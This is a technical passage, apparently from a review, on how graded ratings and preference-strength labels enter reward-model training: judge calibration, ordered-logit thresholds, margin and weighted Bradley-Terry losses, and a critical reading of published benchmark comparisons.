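All three corrections require an assumption about why a judge's scores are high. The judge may be lenient, or may have seen good responses. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because adding a point to a judge's offset and subtracting a point from the quality of every response that judge rated leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

Standardising treats any difference in the average or spread of judges' ratings as a difference in how they use the scale, even when the responses they rated differed in quality. Suppose two judges both report quality accurately, but the first sees responses of quality 4 and 5 and the second sees responses of quality 2 and 3. After standardising, each judge's better response gets +1 and the weaker one gets −1, so the response of quality 3 scores higher than the response of quality 4. Random assignment reduces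 this problem when each judge rates many responses, but not when a judge specialises in a subject or joins after the models have improved.

PEBS estimates each annotator's offset by comparing their scores with the reward model's predictions, so high scores don't raise the offset if the model predicts that the annotator saw good responses. The estimate therefore depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the model scores good code too low, for example, an annotator who rates mostly code will look lenient.

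Quantile matching uses only the two sets of scores, so it can be applied even when people and the judge scored different responses. The comparison in the experiments was fair because both had scored the same responses. If a developer refitted the correction every month against last year's human scores, the corrected scores would hide any improvement in the model, because the newest responses would always get last year's distribution of scores. An ordinal model that assumes the same thresholds for every judge has the opposite problem, because it treats all leniency as quality.

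Having judges rate some of the same responses solves much of this problem, because differences in their scores on those responses can't come from differences in what they saw. One shared response gives a rough estimate of the difference between two judges' offsets, and two of clearly different quality also give an estimate of the ratio of their slopes. In practice, ratings are noisy, so a developer needs more shared responses. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes 32 shared responses to estimate the difference between two judges' offsets with a standard error of a quarter of a point.

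Even when judges rate the same responses, their scores don't show whether a judge who uses 1 and 5 has an extreme style or stronger opinions. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) reports that people who had learned more about cross-national differences chose the ends of the scale more often on questions about behaviour, but not on questions about performance, and suggests that they were more confident in their answers about behaviour. A developer could check whether a judge uses the ends of the scale on every subject. If the judge gives 1s and 5s to everything from poems to tax advice, habit is the more likely explanation. If the judge does this only with medical questions, they may care more about getting those right, and standardising all their scores together would keep the medical scores more extreme than the rest.

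## How do ordinal models learn the spacing from the data?

Ordinal models treat a rating as a report that latent quality fell within some interval, and they estimate the boundaries of those intervals from the data. By contrast, standardising a judge's scores leaves unequal steps between ratings unequal, and quantile matching copies any unequal steps in the human ratings.

### Ratings as intervals

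Suppose a response has latent quality $q$ and each judge perceives it with some random error. The judge gives a rating of $k$ when the perceived quality lies between the thresholds $\zeta_{k-1}$ and $\zeta_k$. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower is $\sigma(\zeta_k - q)$, and the probability of exactly $k$ is

$$P(k \mid q) = \sigma(\zeta_k - q) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - q).$$

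The lowest rating has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one, so the formula uses $-\infty$ and $+\infty$ in their place. This is the ordered logit model. The ordered probit model replaces $\sigma$ with $\Phi$, the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The next table uses thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 3 and a response of quality 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual rating.

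| Rating | Interval | Probability | Loss if the judge gives this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below −2 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| 2 | −2 to −1 | 7.2% | 2.63 |
| 3 | −1 to 0 | 15.0% | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 61.2% | 0.49 |
| 5 | Above 3 | 11.9% | 2.13 |

With these thresholds, the probability of a rating of 2 peaks at a response quality of −1.5, that of a 3 at −0.5, and that of a 4 at 1.5. The step from 3 to 4 is therefore twice as large as the step from 2 to 3. The probability of a 5 has no peak because it keeps rising with quality.

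The model learns the widths from how ratings scatter. For the response in the table, the shares of ratings at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 88.1%. Their log-odds are −3, −2, −1 and 2, and the gaps between these (1, 1 and 3) are the widths of the three middle intervals. A response of quality −1 gets very different ratings, 27% of them 1s and only 2% 5s, but its log-odds have the same gaps. In real data few responses have enough ratings for this calculation, so a reward model has to pool ratings across similar responses. If judges never disagreed about comparable responses, the ratings would carry almost no information about the widths.

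The loss uses the numbers 1 to 5 only as names for the intervals. Replacing them with other numbers in the same order doesn't change the loss, so the model passes the relabelling test.

### Thresholds on the reward difference

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the same model to graded comparisons. The latent variable is now the reward difference $s = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, and the thresholds divide its range into one interval per label. With labels from −3 to 3, there are six thresholds, and a tie corresponds to the interval between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$.

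Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. Each gap between neighbouring thresholds is the exponential of a learned parameter, so it is always positive and the thresholds stay in order. The best learning rate for the thresholds was a thousand times the one for the reward model.

Afsharrad and colleagues derive two losses. The likelihood loss, described above, is the negative log-probability of the judge's label. The all-threshold loss sums a logistic penalty for each threshold, based on whether the reward difference is on the correct side of it. For the label 2 ("better"), the difference should be above the lowest five thresholds and below the sixth. The table compares the losses for a reward difference of 2, with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±4.

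| Label | Interval | Probability | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Below −4 | 0.2% | 6.00 | 14.91 |
| −2 | −4 to −1.5 | 2.7% | 3.62 | 8.91 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 4.7% | 3.07 | 5.41 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 10.7% | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 19.5% | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 4 | 50.3% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Above 4 | 11.9% | 2.13 | 2.91 |

The all-threshold loss penalises large mistakes more heavily, because a label far from the predicted one puts several thresholds on the wrong side. With logistic penalties, each term is the usual log loss for whether the label is above a given threshold. The logistic curve therefore still shapes the distances, although Afsharrad and colleagues present the loss as free of any probability model. Taken literally, their printed rule for which side of a threshold is correct gives a tie and "slightly better" the same targets.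 This conflicts with their probability formula, which places "slightly better" above $\zeta_1$.

For the strongest label, the likelihood loss simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma(s - \zeta_3),$$

which is exactly Llama 2's margin loss with $\zeta_3$ as the margin. So what has changed? For one thing, the labels "slightly better" and "better" now set an upper limit on the reward difference as well as a lower one. In the example, "better" pushes the difference up until it reaches 2.75, the middle of its interval, and pulls it back down beyond that.

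An ordinal model can also learn the margin from the data. Lowering $\zeta_3$ makes "much better" labels more probable, but it narrows the interval for "better" and so makes "better" labels less probable. Training settles on the threshold where the two effects balance. With Llama 2's loss, a smaller margin always reduces the loss, so if a developer made the margins trainable, training would lower them without limit.

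Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that the thresholds in the ordered logit model must be symmetric, with $\zeta_{-k} = -\zeta_k$, if swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the label. Symmetry halves the number of thresholds to learn from six to three. However, they suggest that real judgments may be asymmetric, for example because people criticise more readily than they endorse.

Asymmetric thresholds could also account for a preference for whichever response appears first. With $\zeta_{-1} = -0.7$ and $\zeta_1 = 0.3$, judges would prefer the first of two equally good responses 43% of the time and the second 33%. But if a developer includes every pair in both orders, the data is symmetric by construction, and the extra thresholds don't improve the fit.

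The same losses can replace the ordinary DPO loss, with $s$ as the difference in implicit rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues gave the formulas but did not test them.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If every reward difference in the training data already lies inside the interval for its label, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. In the example, the label "better" has a probability of 50% at a difference of 2. Doubling the difference and the thresholds raises that probability to 71%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution minimizes the loss in this case.

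The proof requires a perfect fit. A single pair on the wrong side of a threshold eventually stops the growth, because its loss rises roughly in proportion to the multiplier. But a large network trained on one label per pair can memorise most of its data. In a run on HelpSteer3 without a penalty, the thresholds and the gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses kept growing throughout training.

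Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This also stabilises the rewards, since the loss ties them to the thresholds. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The thresholds settled fairly quickly at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ they stayed constant for long periods and then jumped. The researchers excluded checkpoints saved during the jumps because the rewards were unreliable.

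As a side effect, the penalty changes the spacing, because squaring makes it pull hardest on the outermost thresholds. For example, if 10% of labels for evenly matched pairs lie above one threshold and 1% lie above the next, the all-threshold loss without a penalty puts those thresholds at 2.20 and 4.60. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the loss averaged over examples, they move to 0.92 and 1.15. The ratio of the outer threshold to the inner one falls from 2.1 to 1.25, although the labels are the same.

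That example holds the rewards fixed at zero. In real training they can also adjust, so the distortion will differ. Part of the learned spacing still comes from $\lambda$, which the developer picks. To check whether the distances are reliable, a developer could train with several values of $\lambda$ and see whether the ratios between thresholds, and between reward gaps, change.

### Pointwise models and their final scores

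A reward model trained with an ordinal loss can still produce cardinal rewards. With graded comparisons, this happens without a conversion step, because policy training uses the same reward that the thresholds divide. Two recent pointwise models predict categories and then convert them back into numbers.

The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, whose basic loss depends only on the order of the rating levels, takes its probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9 from those the language model assigns to the nine digits as its next token. Training raises the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating:

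$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j).$$

Moving some of the chosen response's probability from 6 to 7 helps only to the extent that the rejected response might get a 6. The loss thus neither sets nor learns a fixed value for a step from 6 to 7. To get a reward, the model multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} i\, p(i \mid x,y).$$

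This formula treats all eight steps between ratings as equal. Suppose response A will certainly get a 6, while response B has an even chance of a 3 or an 8. The training formula treats them as evenly matched, but A has the higher reward, 6 to 5.5. If the top two levels were worth 10 and 12 instead of 8 and 9, B would have the higher reward, 6.5 to A's 6.

No other set of numbers would fully solve this. For example, three responses might each have three equally likely ratings: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The average ratings are all 5, and assigning a single reward to each response can't reproduce this cycle.

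The paper did test a different division of the scale in its optional training stage. Replacing three equal regions for "bad", "normal" and "good" with regions of four, two and four levels on a scale from 0 to 9 changed overall benchmark accuracy by only 0.1 points. This suggests that the choice of division has little effect on the order of responses, but accuracy on benchmarks of this kind gives little information about the distances between rewards.

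*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on conversations between people and chatbots, without asking anyone for ratings. A language model classified the user's next message by how satisfied the user seemed: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. The paper moved some neutral cases into the positive categories, dropped the rest, and numbered the remaining four categories 1 to 4. The final dataset has about 186,000 examples.

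The training loss asks three yes-or-no questions about each response, one for every cut between neighbouring levels:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues choose this loss partly because it doesn't assume uniform intervals, and that is true of the loss. But their final reward is $1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$, the expected level. If the four levels had values $v_1$ to $v_4$, the expected value would be

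$$v_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,P(y>k).$$

Adding the three probabilities with equal weight sets every step to 1. This is hardest to defend for the step from error correction to positive engagement, because these categories were two levels apart until the researchers removed the neutral category between them.

The weights can even change which response ranks higher. Suppose one response has probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 of passing the three cuts, and another has 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. With equal weights, the second gets the higher reward, 2.6 against 2.5. If avoiding explicit rejection were worth four times as much as either of the other steps, the first would get the higher reward, 5.35 against 5.00. This reversal requires the network to predict the three probabilities separately. If they all came from one latent quality with fixed thresholds, a response that was more likely to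 pass one cut would be more likely to pass all of them.

Even then, using the expected level as the reward would bring back the ceiling of bounded ratings. A developer with such a model could avoid this by using the latent quality as the reward instead.

### What the noise assumption contributes

Latent quality has no natural unit, so the ordered logit model sets one by fixing the spread of the judges' errors. A reward gap of 1 then means one unit of judging error. If the judges' errors were half as large, every reward gap and threshold would double, even though the responses were the same.

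The spacing also depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution, as it does for binary comparisons. Suppose 50% of judges rate response A at 4 or above, 90% do so for response B, and 99% for response C. The last column shows how KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$ would change the odds of C over B, after rescaling the rewards so that the gap from A to B is 2.20 in both rows.

| Assumed errors | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Change in odds of C over B |
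|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 | × 11 |
| Normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | × 6 |

Going from B to C is the bigger improvement under logistic errors, but going from A to B is bigger under normal errors. The thresholds are just as sensitive to the assumed error distribution. If 1% of a response's ratings are 1s, 9% are 2s and 40% are 3s, the interval for a 2 is wider than the interval for a 3 under the logit model and narrower under the probit.

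A scale with several levels allows a partial check of the assumption that errors are normal, which binary comparisons of a single pair do not. In the first example, the responses of quality 1 and −1 both implied a width of 3 for the interval for a rating of 4. An ordered probit fitted to each response separately would put that width at 1.8 for one and 1.5 for the other. Since the model assumes the same thresholds for both, a developer with enough ratings could reject the assumption of normal errors. A handful of ratings per response isn't enough, but a sample of responses with a few hundred ratings each might be.

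Even unlimited ratings can't determine the spacing of the latent scale, and happiness surveys have the same problem. Suppose quality is $e^q$ instead of $q$, the thresholds are $e^{\zeta_k}$, and the judge's error multiplies quality instead of being added to it. Every rating then has the same probability as before, but qualities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The ordered logit produces distances only because it assumes that errors are additive and equally large everywhere on the scale.

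Constant noise is a strong assumption for preference data. Suppose judges compare a pair of sums and a pair of poems. The better response leads by 2 in each pair, but judges' errors are twice as large for the poems. About 88% of judgments favour the better sum and 73% favour the better poem. Given only which response each judge preferred, a model that assumes constant noise would estimate a lead of 2 for the sum and 1 for the poem.

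Graded labels should help separate the corrected spelling error from the corrected medical advice, because judges can call one "slightly better" and the other "much better". The ordered logit can use this difference, but for 95% of judges to choose "slightly better" for the spelling correction, the interval for that label has to be at least 7.3 units wide. The model then predicts about the same agreement for other pairs near the middle of the interval. If judges agree less on those pairs, the fitted width has to be a compromise. The model could estimate a separate noise level for each pair, but one label per pair would be very little data to estimate it from.

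### Separate thresholds for each judge

Afsharrad and colleagues use one set of thresholds for all annotators. If one annotator says "much better" whenever the lead exceeds 2 and another only when it exceeds 6, the shared threshold will fall between the two. The model will then tend to overestimate the gaps in pairs that the first annotator labelled.

The cheapest improvement for pointwise ratings is to give each judge one number for severity and keep the thresholds in common. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries. It describes the odds of each rating against the one just below it:

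$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_r$ the severity of the judge, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on the attribute, and $\tau_c$ the threshold. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same kind of model for leaderboards, so that a system doesn't rank higher merely because it had a lenient judge.

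In this model, unlike the ordered logit, the thresholds can come out in the wrong order. That happens when some level is not the most likely rating at any quality. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found disordered thresholds on several scales when language models were the raters, even though the language models agreed closely on most items. Merging neighbouring levels can repair such a scale. The ordered logit forces the thresholds into order, so an unneeded level would probably appear there as a very narrow interval.

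One severity number per judge may not be enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), model judges scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. An exploratory analysis found that severity also changed with the quality of the essay. Errors in the human scores could create this pattern by themselves, so the researchers checked it on other essays that two people had marked. They sorted these essays by one person's score and compared the judge's score with the other person's.

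A severity number is also the wrong correction for graded comparisons, because it moves all the thresholds in the same direction, which represents a preference for the first or second response shown. For an annotator who is reluctant to say "much better", the model has to move the thresholds further from zero on both sides.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, goes all the way and gives every model judge its own thresholds and its own slope:

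$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_i\theta - \beta_{ik}).$$

The slope $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply judge $i$'s ratings respond to quality, and dividing the judge's $\beta_{ik}$ by the slope gives the threshold on the quality scale. A judge with twice the slope gets about four times the weight, other things being equal. On a five-point scale, the model has five parameters per judge for each attribute. The older Dawid–Skene method estimates how often a judge gives each rating at each true level, which takes 20 parameters.

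The method needs no human labels, but it needs judges to rate the same items. In Ahn's setting, every judge rates every item, and the evaluation sets range from a few hundred items to 1,600. This is easy to arrange with model judges but expensive with people. Because the slopes let the noise differ between judges, the unit now comes from assuming that qualities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Ahn then converts the estimated qualities back to the original rating scale by averaging the ratings the judges would be expected to give. This conversion keeps the order of the items but changes the spacing between them, so a developer who wanted rewards would do better to use the estimated qualities directly.

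Some thresholds can't be estimated. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a judge who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s has two thresholds instead of four. If a model judge rarely scores below 7 out of 10, its ratings provide almost no information about the lower part of the scale. Choi and colleagues also fit separate thresholds for each version of the judge's prompt, including versions that differ only in typos or line breaks. A developer who changes the prompt may have to estimate the thresholds again.

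Rarely used labels are nearly as difficult. Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs and calls the first response "much better" in five of them. Even if all the pairs had the same known reward difference, the standard error of that annotator's top threshold would be 0.46, which is probably about as large as the gap between some neighbouring thresholds. With 1,000 labels at the same rate, it would be 0.15. For annotators with fewer labels, a developer could shrink each threshold towards the average for all annotators, much as Raj does with slopes and offsets.

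## What have experiments comparing the losses found?

Ordinal models don't require developers to guess the distances between labels, but they are worth using only if the trained models turn out better. Most experiments have tested this by measuring how often a reward model gives the higher reward to the better of two responses. Models trained with different losses usually score within a few percentage points of each other on this measure.

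### Llama's margin and its removal

In an early test for Llama 2, Meta trained the helpfulness reward model with no margin, with the small set of margins (up to 1) and with the large set (up to 3), then checked each version against annotators' choices on held-out comparisons. Average accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small set and 62.9% with the large one.

The improvement came from pairs that annotators considered clearly different. On near-ties, the model trained with the large margins did slightly worse than the one trained without a margin, even though those pairs had a margin of 0. One likely reason is that clear pairs with large margins keep producing large gradients, so near-ties account for less of each update.

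These differences are too small to settle which margins are best. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations. Even if the test used all 14 batches, an accuracy of 63% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Testing the three models on the same comparisons makes the estimated differences between them somewhat more precise than that, but still not precise enough.

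Tripling the margins changed average accuracy by 0.1 points but noticeably changed the distances between rewards, which later training uses. Rewards on the test set split into two clusters, one high and one low, and the larger margins made the split sharper. Meta warned that reinforcement learning could be sensitive to such a shift.

Meta dropped the margin from the loss for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the preference data grew. This makes sense if strength labels mainly compensate for a shortage of data. With more comparisons of similar responses, a Bradley-Terry model can learn from disagreement between judges which differences are easy to see. Meta still used the labels, but to filter the data instead of to set a margin, and trained the Llama 3 reward model only on pairs labelled "better" or "significantly better".

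### Margins, weights and regression on the same responses

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with HelpSteer2-Preference, which has both pointwise ratings and graded comparisons of the same responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories, including Chat-Hard, which contains conversations in which both responses are fairly good.

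| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Regression and the weighted loss scored nearly the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data format matters little as long as the loss fully uses the annotations, including preference strength. The margin loss complicates this conclusion because it used the same strength labels as the weighted loss but scored no better overall than the plain loss, which did not use them. Compared with the plain loss, it scored 4.1 points higher on safety but 3.1 lower on reasoning and 1.8 lower on Chat-Hard.

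The weighted loss beat the plain one by 1.2 points, or about 36 pairs if every pair counted equally. The table gives one score per loss, with no estimate of how much a second training run would differ. The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, which is fair to each method but makes a one-point gap harder to attribute to the loss alone.

They then continued training the regression model with each Bradley-Terry loss. The plain loss lowered its score from 93.0 to 92.7, the margin loss left it at 93.0, and the weighted loss raised it to 93.7. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem to contain partly different information, and the weighted loss was the best of the three at adding the information from comparisons.

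The experiment kept the spacing of the numbers fixed and changed where they entered the loss, so the results don't show whether 1, 2 and 3 are the right numbers. A test of the spacing would compare, say, weights of 3, 2 and 1 with weights of 10, 3 and 1 on the same pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tried turning differences between pointwise ratings into preferences for Bradley-Terry training. They call the early results "comparatively lackluster" but give no figures. They attribute this to people not thinking about how responses compare when they rate them one at a time. Unequal steps between ratings might also have contributed, but ties would have too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

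### The same choice in DPO

The differences between the losses were even smaller when Wang and colleagues used them to train a language model directly with DPO. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares each answer with another model's answer, and on MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers out of 10.

| Version of DPO | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
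|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| With margins | 41.1 | 52.6 | 8.58 |
| With weights | 41.0 | 52.9 | 8.74 |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 3 points either way, so these results don't show which loss is better. Replacing one reinforcement-learning algorithm with another, with the same reward model, raised AlpacaEval from 43.8 to 57.6 and Arena-Hard from 58.6 to 85.0. A developer with a limited budget for experiments would learn more from comparing algorithms than from comparing losses.

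One possible reason the margins did so little is the KL coefficient chosen for the margin version, which was 0.001. If this is the $\beta$ that multiplies the log-probability ratios in DPO, a lead of 3 requires those ratios to differ by 3,000, which training will never reach. The lead then stays near zero, and the size of the gradient stays near $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for margins of 1, 2 and 3. In effect, the margins become weights in the ratio 1 to 1.2 to 1.3, so the experiment hardly tests them as distances.

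Amini and colleagues found a clearer benefit from offsets. In experiments on film reviews and on avoiding toxic text, they plotted each trained model's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model and identified the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both measures. For film reviews, models trained with ODPO made up the whole frontier with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs and 66% of it with 7,500. For toxicity, ODPO models made up the whole frontier with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but only 57% with 10,000.

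These tasks are unusually favourable to score differences. In the film-review experiment, the same classifier's score determines which review is better, sets the offset and measures the trained model's performance, so a gap in the score is by construction a gap in what the experiment measures. This is not guaranteed for human ratings. Amini and colleagues compared their three offset formulas on the same task, so even a clear winner would be little evidence about how to space a five-point scale.

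The data in their summarisation experiment are closer to ordinary preference data, because the offsets came from people's ratings. On 100 prompts, ODPO's win rate over DPO ranged from 48% to 62%, with a standard error of about 5 points. The 62% result is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the 48% result is compatible with no difference or a modest difference in either direction.

Kim and colleagues, whose MMPO turns score differences into target probabilities, also reported better results than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench and RewardBench, along with less overfitting. But any target probability below 1 should reduce overfitting, even if it is 0.8 for every pair. Testing whether the score differences themselves help requires comparing targets that vary with the scores to a constant target.

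### Do learned thresholds beat hand-picked numbers?

Afsharrad and colleagues have the most direct evidence on ordinal models. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with each of six losses. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs. For the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the next table shows how often each loss came first and its average overall score.

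| Loss | Times first | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 7 | 71.1% |
| Weights | 2 | 69.4% |
| Margins | 1 | 69.1% |
| All-threshold | 1 | 68.0% |
| Ordinal likelihood, separate thresholds | 0 | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 1 | 66.8% |

The symmetric model did best, winning four of the six comparisons on RM-Bench and three of the six on RewardBench. It averaged 1.8 points higher than the weighted loss. But the other two ordinal losses averaged lower than both the weighted and margin losses, so the results support only the symmetric model, not ordinal models in general.

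With Zephyr trained on HelpSteer3, RewardBench accuracy was 76.4% for the likelihood version with symmetric thresholds and 68.5% for the one with separate thresholds. This gap is hard to explain by anything to do with judges, and unstable training or ordinary variation between runs looks more plausible. Separate thresholds can take any values that symmetric ones can, and the three parameters they add to a model with billions seem unlikely to lower accuracy by 8 points through overfitting. Afsharrad and colleagues instead take the pattern as a sign that human preferences are symmetric.

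All the experiments used one random seed, so the tables don't show how much scores vary between seeds. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers randomly moved 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training labels by one level and trained the symmetric model on each version. It scored 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% on the original labels. The five scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a rough estimate of the variation between seeds if changing the labels had no real effect. A lead of that size from a single run is weak evidence, though seven first places out of 12 are somewhat stronger evidence than any one of them.

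The ordinal losses also had more settings to tune. The researchers tried six values for the threshold penalty and five learning rates for the thresholds, and the best penalty varied with the model and dataset. They list no alternative margins, weights or target probabilities for the older losses. A stronger test would have tuned these numbers, since the researchers' main complaint about the older losses is that someone has to tune them.

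*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares its ordinal loss with two Bradley-Terry losses, a plain one and one called "with margin" that gives more weight to pairs further apart in labelled quality. The test set has 500 role-play prompts with 5 to 10 responses each. The score is the average of pairwise accuracy and three measures of whether the responses the model ranks highest and lowest belong there.

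| Training data | Plain Bradley-Terry | Weighted Bradley-Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play only | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| Role-play and general | 66.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

The basic ordinal loss matched the weighted loss even though it uses only which response was preferred, not the quality labels. With the mixed data, the weighted loss was slightly better at ordering pairs (75.3% against 74.4%), while the ordinal loss more often ranked a good response first (54.1% against 53.4%). Differences this small on 500 prompts don't show which loss is better. In a separate test on general benchmarks, replacing the ordinal loss with plain Bradley-Terry lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's scores by 1.1% to 2.1%.

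An optional training stage that uses the quality labels raised the ordinal scores to 65.4 and 70.2, a larger gain than either change of loss produced on its own. The gain may reflect the value of labels for absolute quality more than the spacing between them.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict the label itself, which ranges from −3 to 3. This is closer to a test of distances than ordinary accuracy is. On 448 HelpSteer2 comparisons held out from training, the symmetric model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

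The paper's introduction reports a higher figure, about 85% within one level, from a validation set in a HelpSteer3 run where the model was exactly right about 55% of the time. The HelpSteer2 figures come from the only test that includes other losses. To get labels from reward models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, the researchers froze each model and then fitted thresholds to its reward differences.

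The last row of the table is a baseline for the others, a model that predicts a tie every time. About 22% of HelpSteer2-Preference labels are 0 (a tie), and another 33% are slight preferences. If the test set has the same mix, this model would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. Its average error is estimated from these percentages and the published spread of the labels.

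| Method | Exact | Within one level | Average error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordinal model | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Margins, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Weights, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Always predicting a tie | About 22% | About 55% | About 1.4 |

The ordinal model does better than constant guessing, so it has learned something about strength. The other three do worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the thresholds. The researchers fitted these to the same data they had used to train the reward models. A model that has partly memorised its training pairs separates them more widely and reliably than new ones, so thresholds fitted to those gaps won't suit the test set. The margin model came within one level on 77.8% of the training pairs but on only 48.7%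 of the test pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that thresholds added later can't replace joint training. They may be right, but fitting the thresholds on a separate set of comparisons would be a fairer test, and it would take little compute because only three to six numbers need fitting. The ordinal model's rate of exact predictions also fell from 60.2% on the training data to 29.7% on the test data.

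### Does the ordinal model make smaller errors?

Afsharrad and colleagues measure the size of a reward model's error by how far the wrong response's reward exceeds the right one's. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors with an average size of 3.827, while the symmetric ordinal model made 282 with an average size of 0.501. They present this 87% fall in average size as evidence that the ordinal model errs only on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

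The comparison may not be fair, because the two models' training gives little reason to expect a reward gap of 1 to mean the same thing in both. The penalty on the thresholds also holds down the ordinal model's rewards. In a HelpSteer3 run with the penalty, typical rewards on validation data settled between about −2 and 2. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no such limit, and the plain model made errors of up to 20, which are much larger than the ordinal model's typical range of rewards would allow.

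Multiplying every reward from the ordinal model by 7.6 would raise its average error to the plain model's without changing any rankings. A fairer comparison would divide each model's average error by its typical reward gap on pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose that gap is 15 for the plain model and 2 for the ordinal one. The average errors would then be 26% and 25% of the typical gap, and the 87% improvement would nearly disappear. The paper doesn't report these gaps, so the ordinal model may still have smaller errors after this correction.

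The raw size of an error matters if a developer uses both models with the same $\beta$. Smaller gaps would then harm the policy less when they are wrong, but also improve it less when they are correct. Developers normally tune $\beta$ for this reason.

The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, so comparing error counts avoids the problem. Errors fell from 433 to 282, a substantial improvement in ordering, although the result comes from a single run of each model. This is the paper's only comparison with the plain loss, which the main benchmark tables leave out.

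### Does filtering by score gap help?

Other experiments use score differences only to choose or sort the training pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. They then used ordinary DPO to train a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 5,000 pairs from each group. Performance on AlpacaEval rose with the size of the gap.

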